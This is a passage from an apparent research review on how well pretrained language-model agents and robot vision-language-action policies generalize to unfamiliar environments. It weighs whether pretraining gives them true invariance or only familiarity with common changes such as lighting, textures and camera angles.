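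They then trained the model on one text environment at a time and tested it on others, such as a shopping site and a virtual laboratory. In early experiments, scores in the other environments fell as the training score rose. Adding irrelevant details to the observations during training reduced this drop, much as augmentation does for pictures. Keeping step-by-step reasoning on also helped. *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?* (2026) reports improvement in most unfamiliar environments, but a significant gap remained. In both studies, the environments differed in their tasks and actions as well as observations.

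*Connect the Dots* (2026) describes a test that looks similar but isn't zero-shot. In its version of the game FrozenLake, the letters A to D stand for the four directions in a random order that changes with each new environment. The agent has to discover the order and remember it from one episode to the next.

### Invariance or familiarity?

These results may mean that pretraining supplies the invariance that ordinary reinforcement learning fails to produce. A model trained on millions of photographs may represent a mug the same way under any light, and a policy built on that model would inherit this stability. Alternatively, pretraining may only make common changes familiar, in which case the model will fail when a change is unusual enough.

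The small losses under new lighting and backgrounds fit both readings, because web photographs include many kinds of lighting and background. Unusual changes are more useful for telling the two readings apart. With strong, shifting textures, the robot policies lost about a third of their success, even though their pretrained vision system includes DINOv2. This fits the finding by Zelezetsky and colleagues that strong video backgrounds move DINOv2's features in less familiar directions. For pictures, this evidence favours the explanation based on familiarity.

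Even the robot's ability to handle new tables may have little to do with pretraining. Both policies had trained on 16 table designs, and a network without pretraining might have handled new tables after the same training.

Familiarity doesn't fully explain the results, because the language models handled random strings better than dictionary words, which are more familiar. When the rules define each symbol, a model can use the definition instead of what it already associates with the symbol. This is a form of invariance, but it depends on a written definition, which a robot's camera image doesn't provide. *ASPECT* also relies on written descriptions when its language model matches a new object to a familiar one.

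Failures caused by moving the camera are hard to explain under either reading. Web photographs show objects from many angles, so a pretrained model can probably recognise a mug from the side. But the photographs don't show how a robot should move to reach it, so the policy learns that from robot data, which often covers only a few camera positions. In the LIBERO-Plus test that ended at 9.8%, the policy used a frozen vision-language model, so robot training couldn't have damaged what that model had learned from the web. The more likely problem is that recognising an object reliably isn't enough to choose the right movement.

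More invariance can also make an agent worse. *Lights, Camera, Malfunction* (2026) is subtitled "When Illumination Robustness Leaves VLA Models Blind to Color". A robot that ignores colour may cope well with new lighting, but it can't follow an instruction to pick up the red key.
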